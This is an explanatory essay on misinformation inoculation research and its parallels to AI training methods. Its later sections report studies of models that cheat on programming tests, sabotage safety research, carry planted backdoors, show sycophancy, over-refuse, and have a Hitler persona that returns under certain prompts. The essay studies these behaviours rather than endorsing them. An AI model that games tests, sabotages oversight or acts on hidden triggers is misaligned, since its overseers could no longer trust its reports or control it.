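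There are two reasons to be cautious about even this small effect. Viewers could skip the advertisement, so those who watched for 30 seconds may have been more attentive than the control group. Every headline also contained a manipulation technique, so the test could not show whether viewers had become more likely to see manipulation where there was none.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

People may reject more false headlines because they have become better at telling true from false (discrimination) or because they have become readier to call anything false (response bias). Signal detection theory separates the two using counts of hits (here, true headlines accepted as true) and false alarms (false headlines accepted as true).

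Suppose someone reads 100 true and 100 false headlines before training. The table shows two possible results afterwards.

| | Hits | False alarms | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 40 | −0.45 |
| After: better discrimination | 80 | 23 | −0.09 |
| After: more suspicion | 63 | 23 | 0.33 |

A study that used only false headlines would get the same result in both cases. But in the last row, the reader has stopped believing as many true headlines as false ones. This is harmful in ordinary life, where most news is true. If 95 of every 100 headlines are true, the more suspicious reader avoids about one false belief but rejects 16 more true headlines.

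The bias score comes from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$B''_D = \frac{(1-H)(1-F) - HF}{(1-H)(1-F) + HF}$$

The bias score runs from −1, for someone who accepts everything, to 1, for someone who rejects everything. It rises in the second row too, because that reader accepts fewer headlines overall. A higher bias score alone therefore doesn't prove that people have become unfairly sceptical of true news.

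Comparing average ratings of true and false items doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose people start by accepting 95% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. The same increase in suspicion as in the table would lower these figures to about 87% and 23%. The gap would widen from 55 points to 64, even though nobody had become better at telling true headlines from false ones.

### The reanalysis of the games

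Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this method to the data from five earlier papers. They measured discrimination by AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), calculated from people's ratings of true and false items. The table covers the main groups who played a game. Where people took several tests after the game, the second figure is the average of those tests.

| Study | People | AUC, before → after | Bias, before → after |
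|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, first survey | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, compared with Tetris | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Bad News, tests up to 13 weeks later | 58 | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| Bad News, tests up to 9 weeks later | 54 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.20 |
| Bad News, more ambiguous headlines | 480 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.36 |
| Bad News, less ambiguous headlines | 480 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.17 |
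| Go Viral!, survey | 1,771 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |

Bias rose clearly in every study except the one with less ambiguous headlines. Discrimination showed a statistically significant improvement only in the two large surveys, and the improvement was very small. The larger survey had a further weakness. Its true items were about Brexit and President Trump's border wall, which players already rated 6.1 out of 7 on average, so a game was unlikely to make people doubt them. When the true headlines were as obscure as the false ones, as in the comparison with Tetris, players lost trust in both.

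Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games do not improve discrimination and may do harm. The first claim is a little stronger than their figures support. AUC rose slightly in six of the seven rows, and groups of 50 to 100 people are too small to detect a gain of 0.02. The data are good evidence against a large improvement, but a small one remains possible.

Independent tests have mostly supported the criticism. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which four teams of undergraduates repeated the comparison with Tetris on 353 people, using eight true tweets instead of three. Bad News lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true ones by 0.51. It did not improve people's ability to tell true tweets from false ones, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this ability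 than if it had one.

A study of 1,002 people in India was an exception, with a gain in discrimination of 0.45. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants but varied which set came first. The gain shrank to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Bias did not rise reliably either, so the game doesn't always make people more suspicious.

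Practice with feedback may help. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment by Leder and colleagues in which some of the 2,558 participants did feedback exercises as well as playing Bad News. Discrimination improved by only 0.06 in that group, but bias rose less than it did among those who only played (0.16 compared with 0.35).

### The reply and the newer meta-analyses

Supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without increasing response bias.

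*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* analyses 30 experiments with 30,530 people and reaches the opposite conclusion. It also uses signal detection theory and data on individual participants, but finds that inoculation made people more willing to call information false without making them better at telling true from false. Of the methods it compared, only paying people for correct answers improved this ability without making them more suspicious.

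Two analyses of this size cannot both be right about the same effect, so the choice of experiments probably matters. Stafford points out that Simchon and colleagues used only their own research group's studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling 33 of them does not remove it. The result was still strong enough to move him back towards thinking that inoculation works. The video experiments may also account for part of the difference, because they asked people to separate manipulative posts from neutral ones. A manipulative post can be true, so someone could get better at that task without getting better at separating true news from false.

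Studies of particular subjects are just as divided. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 15 studies on health misinformation, with 6,732 people, in which inoculation made misinformation less credible to people and did not change how credible they found correct information. But its own randomised trial found no clinically significant difference between the game and a video about climate change. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a different vaccine game. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one form of inoculation slightly improved people's judgement of false statements that argued for delaying climate action, with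 an effect of 0.11. It made no meaningful difference to their judgement of true statements, which counts against the idea that inoculation always makes people distrust true information too.

In nearly all these experiments, researchers tell participants to judge the items they see, but people scrolling through social media get no such instruction. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people who had learned about emotional manipulation would notice and avoid it unprompted. As the title indicates, the training had only a limited effect. The small gain on YouTube may therefore overstate the benefit in daily use, because a question in that study also prompted people to look for a technique.

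### Fading and booster sessions

In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues measured how long the effect of the game Bad News lasts. In their first experiment, with 118 people in the reanalysed sample, players still rated false headlines as less reliable 13 weeks later than people who had played Tetris did. But the players had also taken tests immediately after the game and one and five weeks later. A second experiment, with 110 people, left out the tests in between, and after nine weeks the effect was negligible. The repeated tests had probably worked as reminders.

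Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the added suspicion followed the same course. It lasted 13 weeks in the group with repeated tests and had largely gone after nine weeks in the other. If the game mostly produces suspicion, reminders may prolong that suspicion too.

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied text, video and game training. They found that text and video could remain effective for about a month, while the game's effect faded sooner. They also tried three kinds of booster session, which repeated the original training, renewed the sense of threat, or refreshed people's memory of what they had learned. According to a summary in Neuroscience News, resistance lasted longest in people who remembered the training well, and reminders aimed at memory extended it.

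McGuire expected the effect to fade because people lose the motivation to defend their beliefs. The booster results suggest that forgetting matters at least as much. If so, a short reminder of the lesson should help more than another warning.

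## What the inoculation comparison explains, and the training methods named after it

Adversarial training broadly resembles inoculation, since both expose a learner to attacks together with the right response, in the hope that later attacks will fail. But Mądry and colleagues took their version from robust optimisation, not from medicine or psychology. Most of the parallels are therefore only structural, and a finding about people may not hold for models.

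Some researchers draw the parallel themselves. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes "model immunisation", in which a developer fine-tunes a model on false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. The "dosage" is the share of the training text made up of false claims, which are kept in quarantine while fact-checkers verify them. This is closer to McGuire's method than ordinary adversarial training is, because the model is trained on each misleading claim together with its refutation.

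### Comparing the parts

McGuire's weakened dose corresponds to the limit on an adversarial attack, such as the largest permitted change to each pixel. But a counterargument has to be weak so that it doesn't persuade the person, whereas the pixel limit is there only to keep the label correct, and the attacker makes the most damaging change it allows. Weak attacks train a classifier poorly, as Mądry and colleagues showed with one-step training, while McGuire's students resisted full counterarguments after seeing them only briefly, followed by a refutation. However, an attack can be too strong for a small network to learn from.

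The refutation corresponds to the correct answer that a developer attaches to each attack. Unlike that answer, a refutation gives reasons, which a person can reuse against a similar argument. PAD comes closer to a refutation because it teaches a chat model to explain what is wrong with an unsafe answer.

Booster sessions are a poor analogy for retraining. People need boosters because they forget, but a deployed model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them. Developers retrain a model mainly because attackers have found something new, so the training must include new attacks, whereas a booster can repeat the old lesson. Further training can also make a model forget what it learned, as Sheshadri and colleagues' tests of forgotten knowledge showed.

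General suspicion in people and over-refusal in models are a much closer match. Each reduces failures without improving the ability to tell good from bad. Researchers could score chat models the way Modirrousta-Galian and Higham scored players of Bad News, with separate scores for discrimination and bias. The causes may differ, though. A lesson about manipulation may make people distrust news in general, whereas a model may refuse too much because its training included few harmless requests that look like attacks.

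Protection can also be narrow in both people and models. It may not extend to new arguments, as with McGuire's students, or to large changes to only a few pixels, as with image classifiers. The immunisation proposal likewise states that corrections of health claims will not protect a model against political falsehoods. People's protection is sometimes broader. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies inoculation theory to teaching people about AI failures, cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which people also resisted counterarguments that the inoculation had not covered. McGuire thought that people come up with more arguments of their own in the days after the lesson; a model does nothing comparable between training and the first attack.

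### Where the comparison fails

McGuire prepared his attacking passages beforehand, so his experiment resembles a test with a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker can instead try thousands of variations on a chat model. A person would grow wary after hearing a thousand versions of one sales pitch, but the model stays the same throughout and often has no memory of the earlier attempts. Every copy of a model also has the same parameters, so an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others, whereas people differ. Success in inoculating people is therefore no reason to expect a model to withstand an adaptive attack.

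Inoculation theory also attributes resistance to a person's beliefs and motives, because someone who sees that a belief is under threat wants to defend it. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make certain outputs more likely, and good outputs do not show that anything like a belief has changed. Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents, for example, behaved well after adversarial training until the real trigger appeared.

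### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting has a similar name but works almost in reverse. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers use it when training data teaches an unwanted behaviour along with something useful. In each prompt, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they leave the answers as they are. They remove the instruction after training.

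Wichers and colleagues give an example from programming. The task is to write a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and the prompt includes one test, which requires the function to return 2 when given 10. The answer in the training data is a function that always returns 2. This passes the test but is wrong for 15, whose smallest prime divisor is 3. A model trained on many answers like this learns to cheat on tests. To inoculate it, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompt that the code should work only for the given test and fail for all other inputs. The cheating answer now follows the instructions. When the trained model later gets an ordinary request without the added instruction, it is more likely to write a function that works.

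Both teams explain this in much the same way. Training changes a model more when the model considered the answer in the data unlikely. Suppose a model gives the cheating answer a probability of 0.01 after the ordinary prompt and 0.8 after a prompt that instructs it to cheat. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.2 with it. With the instruction, the model has little left to learn about cheating, but it can still learn whatever the instruction doesn't account for, such as correct Python syntax.

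The two methods minimise different losses. Adversarial training minimises

$$L(\theta,\; x_{\text{attack}},\; y_{\text{good}})$$

and inoculation prompting minimises

$$L(\theta,\; x_{\text{request}},\; y_{\text{bad}})$$

Adversarial training pairs an attack with a good answer, which penalises the bad response. Inoculation prompting pairs a request for bad behaviour with the bad response. The request gives a reason for that response, so that the model learns less from it. If the model receives the same prompt again, it should behave well after adversarial training but may well misbehave after inoculation prompting. Evidence that one method works is therefore not evidence that the other does.

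### The first results

Tan and colleagues began with a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. The team also tested their explanation by teaching a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar instruction for Alice, who speaks in capitals, had a weaker effect.

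They then studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour for three data sets, but the models trained on insecure code still wrote it.

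Inoculation prompting also protected a model against a planted backdoor. Half of the 12,000 training examples contained a trigger and insecure code. An instruction describing the model as malicious only when it sees an unusual token largely prevented the trigger from working, although the instruction did not name the trigger. Describing the model only as malicious was much less effective.

Wichers and colleagues tested four kinds of unwanted behaviour: cheating on programming tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with a user's wrong answers, and writing abusive replies. Inoculation reduced all four without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This result supports the probability-based explanation and gives developers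 a way to choose an instruction before training.

The result still depends on the instruction's exact wording. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective. The developer also has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for, and longer training may weaken the effect. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to.

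*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) casts doubt on the earlier results on agreeing with users. It rebuilt a similar maths test so that models could not pass by a shortcut, and inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer. A drop in agreement may therefore overstate how much the method helps.

### Reward hacking at Anthropic

The early experiments all used fine-tuning on written answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported results from reinforcement learning on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt presenting the cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic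 began to use the method in training its Claude models.

The models went on cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest a model has learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad intentions, and the prompt breaks this link. In their experiments, when a model was told not to cheat but learned to anyway, its wider misbehaviour got worse, which fits the explanation. Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*, could not reproduce this effect with fine-tuning on written answers.

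Attempts to repeat the main result on open models have produced conflicting results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got several models to cheat consistently, but the cheating did not consistently lead to wider misbehaviour. On average, misbehaviour was highest with the prompt that asked the model to cheat, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The rates were mostly low and the margins of error wide, so Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their study provides little evidence.

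Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, had more success. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned without an inoculation prompt, but with one they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. They did only five runs of each kind, but the result is an independent replication in reinforcement learning.

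The researchers also tried giving the model an excuse for cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents, such as articles describing how cheating helps developers find and repair weak tests. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of cheating, even in debates and under prompts meant to change its answers. Yet when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

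Part of this gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone raised its score on one test. The result held when Jose and Stastny left that test out. In another experiment, documents linking cheating with a style of moral reasoning did make models adopt that style once they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. The study is relevant to the comparison with people because it shows that a model can consistently express a belief that doesn't guide what it learns next.

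Simple prompts may also fail when the cheating is subtle. Jose trained models on programs that looked like honest but lazy attempts, with extra code to make the tests pass. A short instruction to cheat made little difference to the resulting misalignment, and only a long prompt adapted from the one used to create the data removed it. A reader of the post objected that the long prompt might reduce all learning, which the experiment did not test.

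### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model has learned to misbehave under certain prompts, and Dubiński and colleagues found that the range of these prompts can be surprisingly wide. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the sentence about a malicious assistant. After training, harmless system prompts, such as one telling the model to be truth-seeking, also led to misaligned answers, though they had no such effect on the original model.

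In another test, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, all in a distinctive format. When asked to use that format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten inoculated models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the inoculation prompt was restored, these seven did so almost every time. An instruction never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in many cases. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

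These experiments differ from Anthropic's in ways that may explain the weaker protection. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers to the inoculation prompt, so the prompt already accounts for them. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Qwen3 did not benefit from training on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate for one DeepSeek model from 6.3% to 3.1%.

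*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in two Qwen2.5 models, a prompt was more likely to bring back the behaviour if it produced activations similar to those produced by the training prompts. Similarity of activations predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is only a correlation, but it could help developers look for dangerous prompts that do not resemble the original instruction.

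Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, raise the more basic doubt that any fixed sentence in the training prompts can become a cue, so that the model shows what it learned only when the sentence is present. Removing the sentence for the test would then suppress both wanted and unwanted behaviour. In some of their seven setups, training with an irrelevant sentence and then removing it did suppress what the model had learned, and inoculation often suppressed the wanted behaviour too. Training with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt usually restored the wanted behaviour but also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour.

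This cannot be the whole explanation, because irrelevant prompts worked much less well than inoculation prompts in both of the original papers. Riché and Warncke also trained each version only once and used weaker models. Their results still show that inoculation studies should include an irrelevant prompt for comparison and measure whether the model kept the skill it was meant to learn.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found a partial remedy. They took the 5% of training examples that contained only good behaviour, gave them varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt. The model could then learn to show the good behaviour under ordinary prompts as well. In all six setups, unwanted behaviour appeared less often under prompts that did not ask for it, and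 on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour.

The developer has to choose the clean examples carefully, because treating bad examples as clean increased the unwanted behaviour considerably. Inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm. The models still misbehaved when a prompt asked them to, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried training them so that the behaviour depended on a password. A company could then remove the password from users' messages before they reach the model.

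### Preventative steering

Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. As *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes, the program adds the vector to the activations of one layer throughout fine-tuning:

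$$h' = h + c\,v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's activations, $v$ is the persona vector and $c$ is the strength with which the vector is added. The program stops adding the vector once training ends. Suppose that fitting a set of flattering answers would shift the model's activations by 2 units towards sycophancy. If the program already supplies those 2 units, the model can fit the answers without learning the shift, and ideally it is no more sycophantic after training than before. A developer can instead subtract the vector after training, but must then do so every time the model answers.

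Wichers and colleagues regard preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting. It also closely resembles targeted latent adversarial training, but that method teaches the model to give a good answer despite the push, whereas preventative steering keeps the bad answers in the training data and uses the push to account for them. The two methods therefore differ in the same way that adversarial training and inoculation prompting do.

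According to Dubiński and colleagues, a 2026 comparison by Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing carefully chosen ordinary examples into the training data prevented emergent misalignment more effectively than the other methods tested during training, including preventative steering with a vector for "evil". But mixing can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, and it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%.
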